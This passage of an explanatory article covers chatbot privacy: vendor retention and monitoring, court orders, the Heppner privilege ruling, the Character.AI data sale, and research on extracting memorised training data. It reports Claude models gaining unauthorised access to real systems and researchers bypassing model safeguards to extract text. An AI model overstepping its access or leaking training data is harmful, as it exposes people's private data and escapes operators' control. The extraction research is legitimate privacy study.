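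Customers could rely less on trust if they could check which program was running. One way is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report identifying the code. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such tools can support safety checks with stronger guarantees than policy alone. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds this kind of infrastructure. Tetali also acknowledges that software updates, incidents and appeals remain difficult.

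Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, also thinks verification is the hard part. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says the design is feasible but points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta in late November. It is available on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's Foundry service to follow. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment, so the customer has to trust Amazon or Google to run the monitoring properly.

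The 30-day rule remains the default for the latest version, Fable 5.2. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic still offers eligible customers temporary ZDR for their own internal applications while they wait for EFS, but reserves the right to withdraw it. Customers can also keep ZDR by using Anthropic's less capable models, which the rule does not cover.

OpenAI had promised a technical white paper on PSP in September, and by early November its developer documentation referred customers to one. The documentation also listed ZDR with PSP as available but did not include the number of customers who had adopted it.

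The same page qualifies OpenAI's August promise. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after giving them written notice. It may then apply "Private Retention", keeping their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excluding it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead apply "Safety Retention", under which people may read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI's customers can therefore lose ZDR too, but only after individual notice, whereas Anthropic changed the terms for everyone who wanted its new models.

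Neither company had published an independent audit of its design when the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, around the start of September, and neither seems to have published one since. Outside experts can look for flaws in a design by reading a white paper, but they would need access to the running systems to confirm that the company had built what it described.

### Is the monitoring worth it?

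Pogorelec cites a September report in which Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. In July, Anthropic had also disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Hospitals and banks hold confidential information about other people, so catching an attack on one of them also protects those people's confidentiality.

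The amount of storage this requires is less clear. Neither company's announcement says how many attacks it caught only by comparing requests, rather than checking each one separately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but did not show why that should be 30 days.

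Reports also differ on how long customers must keep data under EFS. DeepLearning.AI's article says they must keep it for 30 days, while The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* says they can follow their own retention policies. Neither company has published precise criteria for what it considers unsafe, so a toxicologist or security researcher can't easily predict which legitimate work will trigger an alert.

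Any stored copy can also be stolen or demanded by a court. OpenAI said the US court order to preserve chats did not affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. Under the new designs a copy exists, and neither company has said whether someone suing the vendor could obtain it from the customer. Before the launch, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argued that moving a compulsory copy to the customer's cloud would not restore ZDR. That is right if ZDR means nobody keeps the conversation, but both companies now use the term to mean that the vendor doesn't keep it.

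This is probably a good trade for a large bank, which already keeps confidential records in the same kind of storage and has a security team to investigate alerts. A small law firm may find it harder to protect a new archive of everything its staff have asked an AI system, and it will have to work out for itself whether an alert is a false alarm.

### Using an employer's account

Consumers can't buy any of these arrangements. OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to Free, Go, Plus or Pro accounts, and EFS is for commercial customers. Most people will encounter ZDR through their employer, or through a hospital, bank or law firm that uses AI on their records.

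An employee with a business account is better protected from the vendor because of the training default and the employer's contract. The hospital's approved account is the right choice for a nurse summarising patients' notes, because a personal account would put the notes under consumer terms that the hospital never agreed to.

Even under ZDR, however, the employer can retrieve what its account stores. If the worker in the absence dispute asks the company's assistant for help, the vendor might keep nothing while the employer's cloud account holds the hospital letter, the diagnosis and every draft of the argument. A Safety Case would not contain that text, but staff with access to the storage could read it.

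For this task the worker would do better with a personal account that has training switched off, even though the vendor's terms for personal accounts are weaker. A personal device would also be better, since an employer may monitor what people type on a company laptop.

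## What can override a vendor's promise?

The office worker deletes the chat and the hospital letter, and the 30 days begin. Even if the vendor intends to keep its promise and no employee does anything improper, the letter can still survive or reach a stranger, because the vendor does not fully control what happens to the data on its servers. A judge can order it to keep the letter, police can demand a copy, the letter can be put up for sale in a bankruptcy, and a badly configured database can make it public.

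### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reproduces its articles. Any proof would be in users' conversations, some of which OpenAI was deleting every day. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered even temporary chats, as Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* (2025).

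According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and businesses using the API without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or ZDR customers. When a consumer deleted a chat, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI moved a copy to separate storage.

OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to lift the order to preserve user data, and he refused on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he based his refusal on a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true of a few people, but others delete chats that mention private health problems, and the order required OpenAI to keep those chats too.

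OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in October. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the news publishers had listed, wherever the users were.

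In October 2025 OpenAI said that it still held some user data from April to September of that year, and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. So if an American user deleted a hospital letter in June 2025, OpenAI may well still have had a copy that autumn.

### Twenty million conversations for the other side

The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove names, contact details and identifying numbers. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed over how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI offered to search it for traces of the plaintiffs' work and hand over only the matches, but the plaintiffs wanted the whole sample. Judge Wang sided with the plaintiffs in November, and Judge Stein affirmed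 the decision on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI (2025) had raised several objections on its users' behalf. One was that text can still be private after the user's name is removed. A tool that deletes names and phone numbers leaves in place what people wrote about their money, their immigration status or, in the worker's case, a chronic illness and a formal warning about absences. The users were also not parties to the lawsuit and had no chance to object. The publishers and their expert had themselves estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were specifically relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million.

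OpenAI also pointed out that the same judge had refused to make the Times produce its own employees' chat logs. It argued that a newspaper's prompts deserved no more protection than those of people with no part in the case.

The court accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but thought three safeguards were enough, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). The sample was tiny compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted what the plaintiffs could do with it. Conversations unrelated to the Times were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense because they help show how people use the product. The law also did not require the judge to choose the least intrusive method.

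OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case. Judge Stein answered that the people in that case were recorded in secret, while ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

OpenAI was right about de-identification, and the safeguards don't really address its point, because the people allowed to read the conversation would still be reading the worker's story. But OpenAI's alternative had a serious weakness. If OpenAI ran the search, the plaintiffs would have to trust its search terms. Any one conversation had perhaps a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, or less, so the risk to a given user was small. The precedent matters more. In a separate case brought by music publishers, Anthropic had already agreed to produce a sample of five million prompts and replies.

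### Why a chat is not like a talk with a lawyer

If the worker tells a lawyer about the dispute, the employer generally can't force either of them to reveal what was said. In the US, this attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice, as long as both keep them confidential. Most US states have a comparable privilege for patients and doctors. Nobody has yet created one for people and chatbots, and in February 2026 a federal judge in New York considered whether the existing rules could cover conversations with a chatbot.

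Bradley Heppner, a company executive, knew that prosecutors were investigating him. Without any suggestion from his lawyers, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and later shared the reports with them. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they took about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers said the documents were privileged.

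Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case. He thought it was enough that Claude is not a lawyer, but he also found that the exchanges weren't confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected prompts and replies, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including government authorities, even without a subpoena. Judge Rakoff also cited Judge Stein's ruling in the copyright case the previous month for the view that users have no "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily give to an AI platform.

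Heppner's third difficulty was that he had not gone to Claude for legal advice, which Claude disclaims giving. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not help, because an unprivileged document doesn't become privileged when it is sent to a lawyer. And if Heppner typed something his lawyers had told him in confidence into Claude, he gave up the privilege in that information.

The confidentiality point applies most widely. Judge Rakoff relied on what Anthropic's policy permitted, without asking whether the company had trained on these particular chats or shown them to anyone. For much of 2025, it did not train on consumers' chats by default. A user who switches training off therefore can't be sure of a better result, because the policy would still permit disclosure.

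Heppner also lost on work product, a doctrine that protects material people prepare for a lawsuit. Judge Rakoff confined it to documents made by lawyers or at their request. Other judges have applied the doctrine more broadly. A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a magistrate judge in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in which the plaintiff had no lawyer. He refused the company's demand for all documents about her use of AI. He reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons" (quoted in Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*), so typing notes into one does not amount to showing them to an opponent.

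A Colorado court took a similarly protective view in *Morgan v. V2X*, according to Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026).

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. *Warner* concerned only work product, not attorney-client privilege, as McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes. It was also a civil case, and the federal civil rules expressly protect what a party prepares, with or without a lawyer. Still, these are trial court decisions, and none binds judges elsewhere. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists questions that *Heppner* left open, including whether a private AI tool would change the answer. Judge Rakoff suggested that a client who used Claude on a lawyer's instructions might have a better argument.

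An American in the worker's position, suing an employer without a lawyer, would have a fair chance of keeping the employer from obtaining drafts and notes to the AI. The hospital letter existed before the dispute, and uploading it does not make it work product. Anyone who already has a lawyer should ask the lawyer before typing their advice into a chatbot.

### Should there be an "AI privilege"?

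Some people in the industry want the law to change. In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of an "AI privilege" and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The case for such a privilege is that people already use chatbots in place of professionals they can't afford or can't face, and will get worse help if they have to censor themselves.

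Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Judge Rakoff cites, replies that every recognised privilege rests on "a trusting human relationship". A lawyer owes duties to the client and can be barred from practising for breaching them, but a chatbot has no licence to lose. Christakis objects on more practical grounds that vendors can hardly ask the law to keep outsiders away from conversations that they themselves reuse, review and sell advertising alongside.

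Leaving the idea of a privilege to vendors is also a problem because conversations are often the best evidence against the company that runs the chatbot, such as when a publisher sues it over copying or a family sues it over a death. A privilege that belonged to the user, who could waive it, would avoid much of this problem, whereas one that the vendor could invoke for itself would protect the vendor instead of the user. Neither kind of privilege would prevent a data breach.

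### Police requests and reports to the police

In Heppner's case, the FBI found the documents in his house, so it would have had them even if Anthropic had stored nothing. Police can also seek data from the vendor. Under its published policy, OpenAI requires a subpoena or similar legal process before giving US authorities account details such as a name and email address, and a search warrant or its equivalent before giving them conversations. In October 2025, Forbes reported on what it called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI user data. Homeland Security investigators wanted to identify a suspect in a child abuse case who had mentioned using ChatGPT.

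Forbes also gave OpenAI's figures for the second half of 2024, when the company received 71 government requests and disclosed information on 132 accounts, a very small share of its users. The figures are two years old, and both the number of users and investigators' interest have grown since. They also don't include documents that police find on a suspect's own laptop.

Sometimes a vendor contacts the police without being asked. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when users plan to harm other people, it sends the conversations to human reviewers, who may refer a case to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. It said it was not referring self-harm cases at the time, to respect users' privacy.

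A case in Canada showed how hard it is to decide when to report a user to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a British Columbia user's account over violent content but decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI afterwards told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer a user who had not specified a target, a method and a time.

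That change is hard to argue with after such an event. But a lower threshold also means more reports about people who were venting or writing fiction, and OpenAI's staff have to use a transcript to distinguish them from people who pose a real threat. The worker's complaints about a manager are unlikely to trigger a referral unless they turn into threats.

### When the company itself is for sale

Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, including some that posed as therapists and doctors. Users spent an average of two hours a day on the service, according to a Justice Department filing reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). If a user asked whether a conversation would stay private, the chatbot answered that nobody would share it "without your explicit permission". The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026,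 and its users' conversations became one of the assets it could sell.

The company's written policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the policy "ambiguous" and thought it allowed the sale of at least some chat histories. The wording matters because US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data when a company has promised customers not to transfer it. Before approving such a sale, the court needs a report from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser, and must consider whether the sale would break other laws. The office asked for an ombudsman, and the US Trustee appointed one on 18 November.

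By then the company had a prospective buyer for its app, models and chats. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI named it the opening bidder at $10 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the signed contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The contract included several statements by Character.AI about privacy and users' consent, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer promised no privacy rules of its own after that.

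A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected in late November to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The company held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, and the company had given risk scores to users it had flagged. The attorneys general complained that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests and could resell the chats without telling anyone. They asked the court to reject the terms and keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

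They did not stop the auction. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge let Smirks and Pangs open the bidding on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

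In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says accounts and chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using them, but the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or any associated data. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale but had set a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company hoped to close the deal around the end of the month.

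Leaving out under-18s' data is a real concession, and the attorneys general deserve some credit for it. But it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18, and the data of a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult may still go to the buyer. The buyer is also getting the models. Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models, and notes that US regulators have made other companies destroy models trained on improperly collected data.

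The argument that continuity serves users is partly true for adults, some of whom will want to keep their characters and their history. But they chose to confide in one company and will now have to trust another, and the November contract, at least, didn't require anyone to ask them. The same could happen elsewhere, because privacy policies, including OpenAI's, commonly allow a company to transfer personal data in a merger, sale or bankruptcy.

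### Open databases and public links

A security lapse can also break a vendor's promise. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek quickly closed the database after Wiz reported it, but it is unknown whether anyone else had found it first.

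In early 2026, 404 Media reported a larger exposure at Chat & Ask AI, a popular app that passes users' questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its developer had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that many apps use to store data, so a security researcher could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some of those users had asked about suicide. The companies that made the models were not at fault. When someone uses ChatGPT's model through another company's app, the relevant privacy policy is that company's, not OpenAI's.

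Grok's users exposed their own conversations without realising it. When they pressed the "share" button, xAI created a web page that they could send to a friend, but that search engines could also find. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including medical and psychological questions and at least one password. A few weeks earlier OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT option that let users make shared chats discoverable by search engines, after thousands of them appeared in Google's results. Unlike Grok's users, ChatGPT's users had ticked a box to allow this, though many seem to have misunderstood it.

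A missing password, a wrong setting and a confusing button caused these three failures. Like ChatGPT's breach of March 2023, they could have happened to any web service. They are worse with a chatbot because a leaked chat can contain the diagnosis, the dispute and the worker's private thoughts about both.

### If there is no copy

A vendor that never stored the letter can't produce it for a court, transfer it to a buyer or leave it in an open database. This is why the preservation order didn't cover OpenAI's ZDR customers. Police would have to look for copies elsewhere, as they did at Heppner's house.

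The only remaining way to get the letter is to capture it while the server is processing it. An intruder inside the running system could copy the decrypted text, and so could the vendor if a government or a court ordered it to start recording. The 2025 order told OpenAI to stop deleting logs that it was already making. An order to create new logs would go much further, but the vendor could obey it if the only obstacle were a setting in its own software.

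## Can a model repeat one user's data to another?

If the vendor has already trained a model on the hospital letter, the model might repeat part of it to a stranger even after the vendor deletes every stored copy. This could happen without a court order, sale or break-in. Models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word, and researchers have recovered whole books from a commercial model. But most of the evidence concerns text that appears many times on the public web, so it may not apply to a letter that one person uploads once.

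### How a model comes to store exact text

Each passage in the training data slightly changes the model's weights, and most passages have only a general effect. Thousands of surnames might follow "Dear Dr", for example, so letters to different doctors push the weights in different directions. If the same letter appears hundreds of times, the changes add up until each word makes the next one almost certain. The weights then hold text that the model can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation.

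A model can reliably reproduce a long passage only if it gives each correct token a probability close to 100%. If that probability is 90% for each token in a 50-token passage (about 38 words), the model will reproduce the whole passage in about one attempt in 200, because 0.9 to the 50th power is about 0.005. At 99%, it will succeed in about six attempts out of ten.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the length of the prompt. Each relationship is log-linear, so every tenfold increase, such as from 10 copies to 100, adds roughly the same amount of memorisation.

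A model may repeat distinctive text, such as a patient number, because the text appears almost nowhere else and no other passage trains the model to continue it differently. But such memories may be fragile. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) cites research suggesting that models' memory of text with little redundancy is especially brittle.

### What counts as extraction

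A memorised passage is a practical danger only if someone can extract it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a training example extractable if someone without access to the training data can write a prompt that makes the model produce it verbatim. They distinguish this from discoverable memorisation, where the tester prompts the model with the text that comes just before the example in the training data. Many models reproduce roughly 1% of their training data in such tests.

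Neither definition rules out a lucky guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compared training text with similar text that the model could not have seen. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but tests on newer articles implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be text that was easy to predict. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

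The revised definition has two conditions. The model must give the passage a higher probability than it gives comparable unseen text, and a fixed procedure must be very likely to produce the passage within a realistic number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For some book passages that met the first condition, *p* was around 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, reaching a 95% chance of producing such a passage would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

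The difference between the two conditions can be large. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% could be recovered word for word within 100,000 attempts.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

A large model can memorise some documents even if, on average, it predicts its training text only slightly better than new text. Many researchers had assumed that such a small average difference meant large models would not memorise individual documents. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tested this by generating text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picking out 1,800 suspicious samples. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that more than 600 were verbatim training text. One contained a person's name, address, email, phone number and fax number.

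Some of the strings recovered from GPT-2 occurred in only one training document. But OpenAI had run the model through its training data about 12 times, and a single page can repeat the same string, so the finding may overstate the risk to someone who uploads a letter once.

Three years later, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT for $200. The model had seemed to memorise almost nothing until they found a way around its training as an assistant. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications*, the output included names, email addresses and phone numbers of dozens of people. The technique was specific to that model. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

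In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tried to recover 13 books from four newer commercial models. They ran the tests in August and September 2025 and counted only long passages that closely matched the original. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? | Cost of the main run |
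|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the vendors. Most of their attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and they recovered nothing from a novel published after the models' training cut-offs. Newer models have replaced all four, but the result shows that users can sometimes extract a great deal of memorised text despite a vendor's safeguards.

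Famous books are an extreme case of duplication, because the web is full of copies and quotations. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found that models reproduced popular books more readily, and thought duplication was the likely reason. *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), supports that explanation. They inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often into the training data of the purpose-built Hubble models, and found little difference in how well the models memorised them.

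### Personal details and chat logs

Models also memorise contact details. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of an open model family called Pythia. The version with 6.9 billion weights completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest version completed 2.7%. The researchers supplied the text that came before each detail, which a stranger would seldom have. Some completions may also be guesses, since a person's name and employer are often enough to infer their work email address. A correct guess may still harm the person, but it is weak evidence of memorisation.

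The Hubble experiment gives better evidence on how much repetition matters, because Wei and colleagues randomly chose which invented biographies to insert in the training data and how often. When a biography had been inserted 16 times, someone who already knew most of it could get a missing detail from their largest model, which has 8 billion weights, almost every time. Someone who knew only the name did much worse. In the worker's dispute, the manager would have a better chance than a stranger of getting a missing detail, because the manager already knows the employer, the dates and the wording of the warning.

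Rewording a fact does not fully protect it. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, the models still revealed personal details. If a model is trained on fifty conversations in which a person describes the same illness, they may therefore count as repetitions, even if no two messages are worded alike.

They also inserted chat logs under made-up usernames. With 64 copies inserted, the 8-billion-weight model was given a description of a person and ten usernames, and it picked the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When it had to pick the description that fitted a username, it did little better than chance.

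The finished model had not memorised inserted text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while text from the last quarter was easier to recover. Vendors probably use chats late, to refine a model that has already learned from the web, so this result is not reassuring. Training on more text overall made the inserted text harder to recover. Commercial models have more weights than Hubble's, which increases memorisation, but they are also trained on far more data, which reduces it, so the experiment can't show how much ChatGPT or Claude memorises.

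Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. *TRAP* (2026) warns that a model fine-tuned on medical records can learn one patient's diagnosis as well as the general link between symptoms and disease. Stopping the training early prevents much of this leakage, but not all. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that models can memorise details that appear only in the input, not in the answer they are learning to give. So a model may still memorise users' details even if the vendor trains it only on the assistant's replies and includes the users' messages as context.

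None of this shows that someone can usually recover a sentence typed once into a chat. A single exposure does leave some trace, since Hubble models scored better on some test questions after training on them just once. But a better score doesn't show that a model would reproduce a letter for a stranger who doesn't know it exists. For the worker, the risk from one upload is probably very small, and it grows if the same details recur across many chats.

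### Has a chat ever resurfaced this way?

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a major assistant repeated one consumer's chat to another because the vendor had trained on it. The closest known case is Iruda, a South Korean chatbot that attracted more than 750,000 users within a month of its release. Its developer, ScatterLab, had trained it on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 users of its other apps, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. It had not removed names, phone numbers or addresses from the messages. In April 2021 the country's data protection commission fined ScatterLab about $92,900 for eight violations and rejected its argument that a clause about "New Service Development" amounted to consent.

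Iruda sent strangers other people's private words. But ScatterLab had also put 100 million real messages from women in their twenties into a database, and Iruda replied by selecting one of them. The case is therefore better evidence of careless copying than of what a model's weights can reveal.

The absence of a documented case is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as training data only if they found it in a large collection of public web text, so they would have missed any part of a private chat that ChatGPT produced. A user who received a sentence from a stranger's chat would probably assume the model had made it up, and the stranger would never find out. Only the vendor has the records needed to test this properly.

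Asking a chatbot whether it will leak a user's data is no substitute for checking, because its answer is not based on an inspection of its training data. Christakis asked five assistants how likely it was that unpublished ideas from a chat would leak to other users. All of them called the risk "very low" or "extremely low" and then recommended precautions, such as replacing an important term with "Concept X". Christakis also suggests that vendors publish their safeguards against repeating one user's data to another and the risk that remains, which would be more useful.

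People have seen strangers' chats in other ways. The Decoder's *ChatGPT user finds other people's private conversations and passwords in his history* describes a man whose account listed conversations he had never had. In March 2023 a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. In both cases the material appeared in the chat history, not in a model's reply. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analyses another route, public links.

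### People who never used the product

Training data can include personal information about people who have never used a chatbot. Developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, and Subramani and colleagues write that these collections contain millions of pieces of personal information. The doctor who signed the worker's letter may appear on a hospital website, in a professional register and in a local news story, but has no chatbot account and therefore no setting to opt out of training.

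The personal details a model repeats are often already public, but people publish them for a purpose. The person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them for users of a software project. Carlini and colleagues argued that repeating such information in an unrelated context can still infringe someone's privacy. Correcting or removing the web page does not change a model already trained on it.

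For ordinary people, the risk again depends on how often their details appear in the training data. If a clinic prints a doctor's mobile number at the foot of every page, the training data may contain hundreds of copies. A model is much less likely to reproduce a single mention in an old forum post word for word. Whether a model that can reproduce such details is itself personal data under the GDPR is a separate question.

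### Cleaning the data and blocking the output

The most direct defence is to remove personal details before training. Software can find email addresses and phone numbers fairly well because they follow regular patterns. It is much worse at spotting combinations of details that identify someone, like those in the worker's letter.

Removing repeated text from training data can cut memorisation by up to ten times and also improve the model, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023). But in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, Pythia models trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more memorised text than the ordinary versions. Deduplication also does little to stop a model memorising facts that are repeated in different words.

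A vendor can instead leave the data unchanged and block the output. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so refusals can limit a leak. But according to the survey, blocking exact copies makes slightly altered ones more likely. Changing a word or two would not hide a diagnosis. A filter also needs some record of the text it blocks, which is awkward if the vendor has promised to delete the chat. Users can remove the protection from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Ma and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo the safeguards in Llama 3.1 by changing only a tiny fraction of its weights.

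Unlearning tries to change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a particular text. It would be far cheaper than retraining from scratch. But it is hard to tell whether unlearning has worked, because a model may stop giving an answer while its weights still hold the information. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that in small models, later fine-tuning could bring back email addresses that seemed forgotten, though much less after deliberate unlearning. So if a vendor says it has unlearned the worker's letter, the worker can't easily check.

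### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Suppose *D* and *D′* are two sets of training data that differ in one record, and *M* is the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

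Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. Because the limit applies to the model, it also applies to anything someone later gets the model to write.

With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome that had a 1% chance without the worker's letter can have at most about a 7.4% chance with it. This limit is very strict for a secret that nobody could guess, such as a random ten-digit patient number in the letter. A model that never saw the letter would have a one in 10 billion chance of producing the number in one try. Training on the letter could raise that to at most about 7.4 in 10 billion, plus δ.

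To achieve this, the training software calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights that was trained this way from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google tested it on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model it compared.

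The guarantee applies to each 1,024-token sequence rather than to each person. Google's data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For seven copies, the combined limit is e¹⁴, a factor of about 1.2 million, which is too loose to guarantee much. A long chat history would have the same problem unless the vendor treated everything from one user as a single record.

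Model quality also drops. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the similar-sized Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. They had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the original article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. In a separate experiment, a small model trained with ε of 13 or less learned none of the invented facts in its training data, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. The noise that keeps a model from learning a patient's diagnosis can also keep it from learning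 public facts, such as a country's capital, if too few documents mention them.

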